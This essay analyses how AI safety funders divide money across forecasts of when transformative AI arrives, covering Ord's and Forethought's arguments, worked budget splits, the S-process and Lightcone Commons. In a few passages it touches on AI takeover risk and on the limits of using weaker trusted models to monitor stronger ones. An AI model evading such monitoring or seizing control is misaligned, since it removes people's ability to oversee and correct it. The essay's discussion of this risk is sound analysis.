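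Timelines differ in this way from the dispute over prosaic and theoretical research, where each side may think the other's work is nearly worthless. A budget based entirely on Kokotajlo's March forecast would still have funded some work meant for arrival in the late 2030s, and one based on Ord's would fund some work meant for arrival next year. Splitting money between the two forecasters is therefore not the same as splitting it between early and late arrival.

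Splitting the budget by timeline can lead to worse grants. Suppose one manager has $1 million for early AI arrival and another has $1 million for late arrival. Each can fund a specialised project that does 10 points of good if AI arrives on that manager's date and none otherwise, or a general project that does 6 points whenever AI arrives. Both managers prefer the specialised project, so the funder gets 10 points in either case, while two general projects would have achieved 12. A funder who rates every grant against the whole range of dates would choose the general projects without any negotiation between managers.

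Two budgets could also neglect medium timelines. In March, the most likely presidential term in Kokotajlo's forecast was 2029 to 2033, which is too late for emergency measures and too early for most plans that take a generation.

Ord warns governments against responding to a broad forecast by picking whichever plausible date is most convenient, or by waiting for the uncertainty to clear up. By the time it does, it will be too late for anything but hasty reactions. In July he compared this to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, even though they would take more than a year to finish.

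### Reasons to favour early arrival

The simplest reason to favor short timelines is that they are more neglected. If AI transforms the world in 2028, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each person's work matters more. If that happens in 2040, governments and philanthropists will have had many more years to notice the danger and pay for research.

AI that arrives early is also easier to plan for. In 2028 the US president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as now. By 2035 the current leaders may have gone bankrupt, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. A grant that depends on a good relationship with one American company could be very useful if AI arrives in 2028 but useless if it arrives in 2035.

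The danger may also be greater if AI arrives early. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that progress after AI research is fully automated will probably be faster if that happens soon. The most practical safety plans use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, and they work less well when each model is far more capable than the last. However, today's models learn from human writing and so may be unusually easy to align, an advantage that a later kind of AI might lack.

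Suppose advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, which would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of arriving late, which would carry a 2% risk. Early arrival then accounts for 4 of the 5.6 percentage points of total risk, or 71%. But a funder also needs to know how much of each risk money can remove. Someone who thinks early arrival almost guarantees a catastrophe should put more into later scenarios, where money could still help.

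Another argument is that work aimed at long timelines can wait. If AI arrives in 2027, only work done now will help. If it doesn't, people can turn to longer projects in 2028 and will have lost only a year or so. Switching in the other direction is much harder, because someone halfway through a ten-year project cannot speed it up if forecasts shorten.

This argument applies better to researchers' time than to money. A researcher can't save this year's working hours for 2030, so a year spent on long projects leaves no time that year for urgent ones. A funder can spend each dollar only once but can save it for later, so for a funder the argument is mainly about when to spend. It suggests that most of next year's grants should prepare for early arrival while the money for later dates stays invested, but it doesn't show that early arrival deserves a larger share of the total.

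Work that prepares for AI arriving early can still be useful if it arrives later. Forethought gives the example of urgent research that builds up a community of researchers, who can move to other problems if AI takes longer than expected. Longer projects rarely help if AI arrives early, because they would still be unfinished.

### Reasons to favour late arrival

Some work has to start early because it grows. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community has grown by about 10–25% a year. At those rates a field would be 2 to 6 times as large after eight years, while money invested at 5% a year would be only 1.5 times as large. If a grant today adds to a field that keeps growing at 15%, its effect triples in eight years, so a funder who kept the money invested instead would have lost about half of the possible benefit. Forethought acknowledges that a movement can also die out, change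 its values or lose its money, and that a realistic growth rate should allow for this.

Ord has seen this kind of growth. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. About ten years ago he didn't know what the researcher Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", now a field with hundreds of specialists.

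Other work takes time because each step depends on the one before. A student must finish a degree before leading a research group, and a state legislator may need two or three elections to reach national office. Forethought thinks that teaching students about AI safety, supporting junior politicians and helping to build a safety community in China are worth much more if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 than if it arrives in 2027. A funder who puts off this work until AI's arrival looks further away can't make up the lost years by spending more.

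For large funders, the most important argument may be that they could not spend all their money well at short notice. If AI arrives in 2027, Forethought expects a shortage of capable people rather than money, and doubts that projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars in time. With more time, funders can start organisations and train staff. If progress is slower, they may also have a long period in which they can use AI systems that are about as capable as human researchers but still under control. A funder could then pay for thousands of copies of such a system without recruiting or training more researchers.

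### A book that takes five years

Ord's clearest example of slow work is a book, which takes about five years to influence anyone. An author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for it to come out, and then wait another year or more for it to have an effect. After *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, Ord thought there wasn't time for another.

He now thinks this was a mistake. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if he could be sure of having the time. It is still the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best project that pays off at once. In general, a slow project is better when

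value if finished in time × chance of finishing in time > value of the best immediate project

The book has to be twice as good as the immediate project if the chance of AI arriving first is 50%, and five times as good if it is 80%. Ord argued in July that losing even half the value hardly matters for a project with 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. Few projects are that good, but differences in impact of two or three times are common. In March he guessed that an option that takes 5 to 10 years and would otherwise be someone's best would still be the best about half the time.

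The calculation counts only the loss of the book if AI comes first, but the author has also given up five years of urgent work. If that work would have been especially valuable in that case, the book has to be even better to justify writing it. Ord similarly says that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

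Ord thinks most governments do too little to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety put too much of their effort into it, and that some have gone from hedging against early arrival to betting on it. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what the field spends on each possibility.

In July he recommended that people specialise and that the field as a whole cover every plausible date. Someone at an AI company who can improve its safety practices this year should do that. Someone with a rare chance to found an institution or rise to a senior government post over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. For funders, this means they can make good grants aimed at a single date and judge the balance between dates across the whole portfolio.

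### How much is a safe outcome worth at each date?

Forethought's January 2026 note on timelines compares three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It compares them by leverage, which is how much a given effort would improve the outcome if that scenario came true, and leaves aside how likely each scenario is.

It distinguishes two aims. A project that lowers the risk of an AI takeover is worth

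reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

A project that improves the future in other ways, for example by making it harder to use AI in a coup, is worth

improvement in the future if there is no takeover × chance that there is no takeover

People who compare timelines usually consider only how much they can reduce the risk. Forethought mainly argues that preventing a takeover is worth less if the world would probably have gone wrong in some other way.

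To estimate the value of a future without takeover, the two authors assumed that it depends on the chance of reaching a future close to the best possible. They each guessed the probability of meeting each of four conditions and multiplied the four numbers. The first author's guesses were as follows.

| Condition over roughly the next century | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% |
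| No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Their values develop well, and they can make deals with people who disagree | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

By these figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 as in 2027. The second author's values for 2027, 2035 and 2045 are 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, which give a ratio of 1.54 between 2035 and 2027. Both authors thought that very fast progress in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They marked down 2045 mainly because they thought China would be more likely to lead by then, and that a Chinese lead would carry a much higher risk of extreme concentration of power.

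By these ratios, someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 instead if they could reduce it there by more than about 1.3 points on the first author's figures, or 1.5 on the second's. This comparison leaves aside how likely each scenario is. Forethought thinks many experienced researchers and policy specialists could meet the threshold for 2027 because they can start at once. It is less convinced that funders could, since money is harder to use quickly, and advises them to focus on dates closer to 2035. For projects that would improve the future in other ways, it tentatively recommends planning for 2045, when it thinks the chance of avoiding a takeover is highest.

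These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. The authors describe several of them as guesses that they can't fully explain, and say that if they had done the exercise on another day, they might easily have found that 2027 was worth the most. Their estimates of the overall value differ by a factor of three to five, depending on the date, mostly because one author thinks it far more likely than the other does that good enough values will have power. There also seems to be a small arithmetic error, because the first author's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14.

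The method also depends on a particular view of what matters. Someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today would think an AI takeover about equally terrible at any date. For them the three values are the same, so the adjustment has no effect.

### Dividing $100 million between three dates

Forethought's values can be combined with probabilities to divide a budget. Suppose a funder wants to reduce the risk of takeover and gives the 2027 scenario a probability of 40%, 2035 also 40%, and 2045 the remaining 20%. Suppose too that returns are logarithmic, and that doubling the money removes the same amount of risk in all three scenarios. As in the earlier examples with logarithmic returns, the best share for each scenario is proportional to its probability times its stakes. On the first author's values, these products are

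- 2027: 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.084
- 2035: 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.108
- 2045: 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.028

They add up to 0.22, so the 2027 scenario gets 0.084/0.22, or 38% of the money. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of 40, 40 and 20%, and equal value at every date | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| The same probabilities, with the first author's values | 38% | 49% | 13% |
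| The same probabilities, with the second author's values | 33% | 51% | 16% |
| The first author's values, and effort achieves twice as much in 2027 | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| The first author's values, and probabilities of 80, 15 and 5% | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| The first author's values, and probabilities of 20, 35 and 45% | 21% | 47% | 32% |

The value of the future matters least. Using the first author's values instead of equal ones moves less than a tenth of the budget, and the second author's much lower values give similar shares, because the shares depend only on the ratios between values. If the same increase in spending removes twice as much risk in 2027 as at the later dates, as neglect might imply, the 2027 share rises by 17 percentage points. The choice of forecast matters most. The 2027 share is 78% for a funder who broadly accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast and 21% for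 one whose views are close to Ord's (last two rows).

The example also assumes that money spent on one scenario does no good in the others. Suppose instead that if AI arrives after 2027, each dollar spent on the 2027 scenario does as much good as 25 cents spent on the correct scenario. With the original probabilities and the first author's values, the best share for 2027 then rises from 38% to 68%. The 2035 scenario gets the other 32%, and 2045 gets no money of its own because it benefits enough from the work done for 2027. A funder could therefore learn more by finding out how much work for 2027 also helps in later scenarios than by refining Forethought's estimates of the future's value.

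The best split also depends on what other funders spend. Suppose they already spend $100 million, with 70% on the 2027 scenario, 20% on 2035 and 10% on 2045. To bring the combined $200 million to the shares in the second row, the funder should give only about $6 million of its own $100 million to 2027, $78 million to 2035 and $16 million to 2045. If Ord is right that the AI safety field is already betting on early arrival, a funder with fairly short timelines could still do the most good by funding slower work, but it would need to know the field's actual spending to be sure.

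### What a fixed budget for short timelines would add

A funder can make all these calculations with a single budget, because people who disagree about timelines can still share the same aim. The exception is a funder with separate budgets for preventing AI takeover and for improving the future in other ways. By Forethought's reasoning, the second budget should focus on longer timelines than the first, but the funder could still weigh all timelines together within each budget.

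The best argument for reserving a fixed share of funding for short timelines is that forecasts change so much. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that Kokotajlo's median for roughly comparable milestones was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 in December 2022. By March 2026 it was back to 2030. The pace of revision was also uneven in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that their timelines hadn't changed much, less than three months before the large revision in November.

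Suppose a funder divided its budget 38/49/13 in October, then changed its probabilities from 40/40/20% to 80/15/5% because of METR's report. The best division would now be 78/19/3. Keeping the old division would be as bad as losing 28% of the budget if the new probabilities are right, while switching would be as bad as losing 31% if the old ones were right.

| Response to the new forecast | Loss if the new probabilities are right | Loss if the old ones were right |
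|---|---|---|
| Keep the old shares | 28% | none |
| Move halfway | 9% | 8% |
| Move all the way | none | 31% |

A funder who doubts the new forecast is wise to move only halfway toward the split it implies, since that avoids most of the loss whether the forecast is right or wrong. A fixed budget is a cruder way to be cautious. It protects the funder from overreacting, but by 2028 it could leave the funder dividing its money according to beliefs it no longer holds.

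Separate budgets have a practical advantage too. Staff who look only for projects that will help within a year or two can get to know the people who could start immediately, and can approve grants quickly without comparing each one with a doctoral programme. Coefficient Giving has a team for short timelines. This fits Ord's advice to specialise, and the funder doesn't have to commit to giving the team the same share of the money for years.

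If the short-timelines team judges grants only by what they would do if AI arrives early, it may ignore harm in the other scenarios. Ord worries that people who warn that AI will arrive by a certain year will lose credibility if it doesn't. Suppose a campaign warning of superintelligence in 2027 would do 10 points of good if AI arrives early, but 8 points of harm if it doesn't, because the field would lose influence. A technical project would do 6 points of good if AI arrives early and none otherwise. The short-timelines team would choose the campaign. But at a 50% chance of early arrival, the campaign is worth 1 point on average and the technical project is worth 3.

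A fixed share can also be more than a team can use well. For the funder with $100 million, 38% is $38 million, which it could probably spend within a year. For a funder with $10 billion, it is $3.8 billion, and if the team must spend that before the end of 2027, the last grants will be poor. The team should be free to leave money unspent. Each time a scenario's date passes without the AI it describes, the money left over should go to the later scenarios.

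## How do funders of AI safety divide their money now?

In 2021 a reader asked Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, whether it divided the money within each of its three main worldviews, for example between short and long AI timelines or between policy and research. Cotra replied that it had no "firmly-articulated" divisions beyond the three. Staff did consider other differences between grants, such as whether a project might get very little feedback on its results, whether its supporters might be deluding themselves, and whether the case for it felt like a "Pascal's mugging", an argument that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. These doubts could change how much money a project got, but Cotra described no fixed shares based on them.

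Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has still not announced separate budgets for rival models of AI risk. The much smaller Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closer to this, but it divides its money among the people who recommend grants rather than among worldviews.

### Coefficient Giving's AI teams

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

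In 2025 Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving started a team to work out what the funder should do if AI transforms the world within the next few years. The funder's other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across timelines. Coefficient Giving describes the new team's job as planning and has not announced a separate budget for it.

Shorter timelines have instead affected the whole AI programme. Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking cites them as a reason to give more and decide faster, but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI takes longer. Coefficient Giving also expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money well. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, it considers money they receive today worth more than money they receive in two years. A funder who expected AI to arrive late could give early for the same reason.

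A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This gives each grantmaker more room to act on their own model of AI risk. If their models differ, Coefficient Giving may be diversifying without setting a budget for any model, though outsiders can't tell how much the models differ.

### How the S-process works

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants by a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". Tallinn recruits a new group of evaluators, called recommenders, for each round, and has looked for people with varied perspectives. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the main steps, which have changed little since:

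1. Each recommender draws a curve for each application they assess, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding.
2. The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how useful it would be to let that person direct another dollar. These curves determine how much money each recommender controls.
3. A computer simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend. On each turn, a small sum goes to whichever application that recommender's curves rate highest, given what it has already received. In 2021 the sum was $1,000.
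4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves, and the computer runs the simulation again. Their curves become final at the end of the last meeting.
5. The funder can adjust the resulting grants, or make others that the process did not recommend.

Suppose the funder lets two recommenders, Ana and Ben, direct $300,000 each, and they take turns giving $100,000 at a time. Three projects have applied, and each could use up to $300,000. The first two rows show how many points of good each recommender expects from a project's first, second and third $100,000.

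| | Alignment theory | Audits of AI models | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's scores | 9, 8, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 7, 6, 5 |
| Ben's scores | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 9, 7 | 8, 6, 5 |
| Grant if they take turns | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Grant if a panel averages their scores | nothing | $300,000 | $300,000 |

Ana gives her first two sums to theory, and Ben gives his first two to audits. Ana then gives $100,000 to the course, which she rates at 7, compared with 6 for more theory. Ben would also have paid to start the course, but now that Ana has done so, he prefers to finish funding the audits.

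Averaging the scores leaves the theory project with nothing, as it did with the ten reviewers in the earlier example. To avoid this, the fund designed the S-process to favour projects "that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that everyone likes.

If Ana's and Ben's points are worth the same, taking turns does slightly less good than the panel, with a combined score of 73 against 78. But Ana and Ben may be using different scales. If Ana multiplied all her scores by ten, the panel would fund exactly what she would have chosen alone with $600,000. Taking turns would give the same result as before, because it depends only on how each person ranks the options. The S-process, like separate budgets, therefore needs no common unit of value. Each recommender can also see what the others are funding, so they are less likely to pay for the same thing twice.

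Relying on one person's enthusiasm can lead the fund to support harmful projects. If each of twelve recommenders has an independent 10% chance of badly overrating a harmful project, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them will want to fund it. The fund marks a grant with an asterisk for each recommender who publicly disowns it. Asterisks don't block the money, though Tallinn can still refuse to pay. In 2025 the fertility start-up Ovelle Bio had two asterisks and a recommended grant of $667,000.

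The risk is greatest when money is plentiful. The 2021 round had so much money that a project usually needed only one recommender who thought it was better than nothing. By 2026 this had changed. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, explains that he would have been happy to see his choices get far more than the round could offer.

Recommenders can also gain by hiding what they like. If Ana pretended the course was worthless, the simulation would spend her last $100,000 on theory, and Ben would pay for the start of the course. She would gain 2 points by her real scores, and Ben would lose 7. Mowshowitz thinks the fund is unusually good at getting people not to do this and at excluding those who try.

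Time is a more immediate problem. The 2026 recommenders had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter, and the fund expected each person to spend about 30 hours on the whole round. That allows about 9 minutes per application, even if none of the time goes to meetings. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the expected hours and still felt short of time. He was also unsure how a single curve could reflect so many conflicting considerations.

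### Tracks with loose boundaries

Since 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has run two specialised tracks alongside its main one. The Freedom Track is for work on stopping AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track is for work on using AI to empower people who have little power. For 2026, it added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

| | 2025 estimate | Recommended in 2025 | 2026 estimate |
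|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12 million | $15.0 million | $10–20 million |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $14.0 million | $2–4 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | $2–4 million |
| Average of all recommenders | no estimate | $3.6 million | no estimate |
| Each of the three themed rounds | no round | no round | $2–4 million |

These divisions mostly reflect values and causes rather than views about how AI might go wrong. No track is for short timelines or theoretical research, though the fund does support some theory. In 2025, seven recipients that clearly work on theory, including the singular learning theory group Timaeus and the researcher John Wentworth, were recommended for grants totaling about $1.9 million. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than 80 times that total.

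Recommenders in any track can support any eligible application, so the tracks are not strictly separate budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) acknowledges that recommenders crossed track boundaries so often that the tracks became less meaningful. The Freedom Track's three recommenders directed 3.5 times as much money as the top of their estimated range, but applications that flagged freedom and not fairness got only $1.1 million in total from all recommenders. The fund's 2026 estimates are therefore a weak guide to how much each track's recommenders will direct.

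MIRI's recommended grant shows how much the choice of recommenders can matter. It included $1.56 million from the Freedom Track but only $46,000 from the Main Track. The smaller sum doesn't necessarily mean that the Main Track's recommenders thought little of MIRI's work. Two of the six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, help run MIRI, and in 2021 the fund didn't let people recommend organisations with which they had a conflict of interest.

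The fund also tested averaging on a small scale with a simulated recommender, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender". Its curves were the average of everyone else's, weighted to give each person equal influence. Its largest grant was $676,000 for the research organisation FAR AI, which got only $243,000 from all three tracks combined. It gave nothing to MIRI or to PIBBSS, a research group that got $1 million from the Freedom Track. Part of the difference may be that other recommenders had already given MIRI and PIBBSS as much as the average curve justified. Even so, these grants show that averaging tends to support different organisations from the ones a few people strongly favour.

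The themed rounds are much closer to separate budgets. Each has its own recommenders, and only they review its applications. As under Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan, an animal welfare project doesn't have to compete with AI safety projects. The fund created these rounds partly to reach organisations that earlier rounds had overlooked. About $29 million of the fund's $34 million went to AI in 2025, and about $2.5 million went to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

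### Splitting the bill

The S-process began as a way for Tallinn and a few other funders to use many people's judgement. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026, extends it to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform, expected about $20 million in grants in the first round (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. The first grants have since been decided.

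Habryka wanted to solve a problem that arises whenever several funders like the same project. Investors want to back a promising company early because they get a larger share for their money, but Lightcone Commons points out that donors would rather give last. If someone else pays for a project that everyone likes, a donor has more left for the causes that only that donor cares about. Ana's trick with the training course worked for the same reason.

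On the platform, each funder lists how they would spend their money, starting with whatever they value most. They can list projects, or evaluators whose choices they trust. When several funders want to support the same thing, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round.

Suppose one funder has $6 million and wants to give a project up to $100,000, while another has $2 million and wants it to have $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Each pays $75,000 in total, although one has three times as much money, because the smaller funder wanted more for the project.

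This rule divides costs between funders with different worldviews, who need to agree only on the project. It doesn't stop a funder from hiding their interest in a project that others will pay for. But when one funder changes their budget or list, the others can respond, and a round ends only when everyone approves their own final grants. Funders can't veto each other's grants, so two of them could still pay for opposing campaigns unless they made the kind of deal Ord describes.

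Lightcone Commons has no special tracks. Habryka considers them too "opinionated" for a platform meant to be neutral, but lets funders organise their own. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to one such fund, sponsored by the non-profit Ought, and also enters them in the general round. Evaluators don't have to consider every application, so someone who understands only theoretical research can rank theoretical projects and ignore the rest. Any funder who wants a budget for theory can create one by giving that evaluator some of their money to direct. Evaluators normally earn 2% of the money they direct, so they have an incentive to attract as much as possible.

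### One funder's portfolio and the whole field's

Funders specialise, so one funder's split can differ from the field's overall split. Reducing risk depends on the total amount that each kind of work receives.

A few large funders account for most of those totals. The figures below are rough estimates of what each will give to AI safety in 2026, based on public information from mid-year.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 |
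|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $23 million |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, the OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 56% of the total, and the top three funders together account for about 89%. Funding was more concentrated in 2025, when Coefficient Giving provided roughly 70%. These totals exclude what governments and AI companies spend on their own research, and they include some money twice because funders sometimes give to each other.

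The list also makes the field look more varied than it is. Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is also the largest donor to Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main funders, also gives through Lightcone Commons. Mowshowitz and Soares have chosen grants for both Tallinn's fund and Habryka's platform. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. If they direct $1.8 billion this year, they average $30–60 million each. When so few people choose most of the grants, a mistake they share can affect the whole field, however many budgets there are.

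Many of the donors also depend on the same industry, AI, for their wealth. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and AI company employees obviously are. Chen also asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose most of their value, for instance 80%, within two years. A commenter on a draft reported that the AI model Claude's estimate was 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher.

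Such a crash would be especially bad for money reserved for long timelines. Suppose a funder keeps $49 million in AI company shares to spend on work that assumes advanced AI will arrive in 2035. If progress stalls and the shares fall by 80%, the funder will have $9.8 million left just as a late arrival becomes more likely. Another commenter suggested that this may not matter much, because funding would be worth less then. That seems doubtful for slow work such as training researchers, which is most useful if AI takes longer. A funder can reduce the risk by keeping the money for later scenarios in investments that don't depend on AI.

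### What a small donor should do

A small donor who divides a gift between worldviews is treating it as if it were the whole field's budget. Suppose a donor with $10,000 has 70% credence in the prosaic view of alignment and 30% in the theoretical view. Suppose also that other funders already spend $800 million on prosaic research and $200 million on theory, and that returns are logarithmic. The expected good from the next dollar is then in proportion to

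- 0.7 / 800 = 0.000875 for prosaic research
- 0.3 / 200 = 0.0015 for theory

The donor should give the whole $10,000 to theory, because splitting it 70/30 would do 29% less good. Theory would remain the better choice until it had received about $143 million more, so a small donor doesn't have to worry about giving it too much. With different figures, prosaic research could just as easily be the better choice.

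The same reasoning applies within each kind of research. A small donor can do more by finding a good project that large funders have missed than by adding a little to everything. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many good proposals so that it can concentrate on those it considers most important. One of its grantmakers has also said that organisations it likes may still need money, because some want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, some have only recently found a way to use more, and others are waiting for staff to have time to reassess them. New money may not close these gaps soon, because there are too few grantmakers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend.

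Filling a funding gap does less good if another funder was about to fill it. If there is a 60% chance that Coefficient Giving would have paid for a project next month, a $10,000 gift adds only $4,000 to the project on average. The other $6,000 in effect goes to whatever Coefficient Giving funds next. The donor can ask the organisation what funding it has applied for and what it would do without the gift. Large funders rarely have time to investigate very small projects, so a donor who knows such a project well may have an advantage.

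Matching pledges can make a small gift go further. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered $9.7 million on condition that organisations raised money from other donors. At a one-to-one rate, a $10,000 gift would release another $10,000 from Tallinn. But if other donors would have met the condition anyway, the gift releases nothing extra. Lightcone Commons does not favour applications for matching pledges.

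### What published grants leave out

Manifund's *Trace* database combines records of AI safety grants from public sources. Such records can show who received money, how much and from whom, but not how a funder's credences shaped its choices. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish how much it expects to spend on each timeline. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes each track's recommendations, but recommenders decide whether to share their curves. Public records also omit most rejected proposals, so outsiders can't check whether a different division of the money would have funded something better.

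Outcomes are even harder to compare. A commenter who has sometimes been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found it apparently contradictory that Coefficient Giving has struggled to hire enough qualified grantmakers, while the fund lets temporary recommenders direct millions of dollars after a month or two of part-time work. The commenter argued that if the quick method works, Coefficient Giving could copy it, and if it doesn't, Tallinn's fund may be doing harm. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the jobs are different, because Tallinn's recommenders mainly respond to applications, while his own team spends much of its effort working out what is missing and finding someone to start it.

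No public evidence shows whether funders who split their budgets get better research. The 2025 round could provide a small test. In five years, reviewers could compare the work of organisations that the average recommender favoured with that of organisations only one or two recommenders strongly supported, without knowing how each grant came about. But many organisations that Tallinn funds also receive money from Coefficient Giving, so it would be hard to credit either funder's method with the results.
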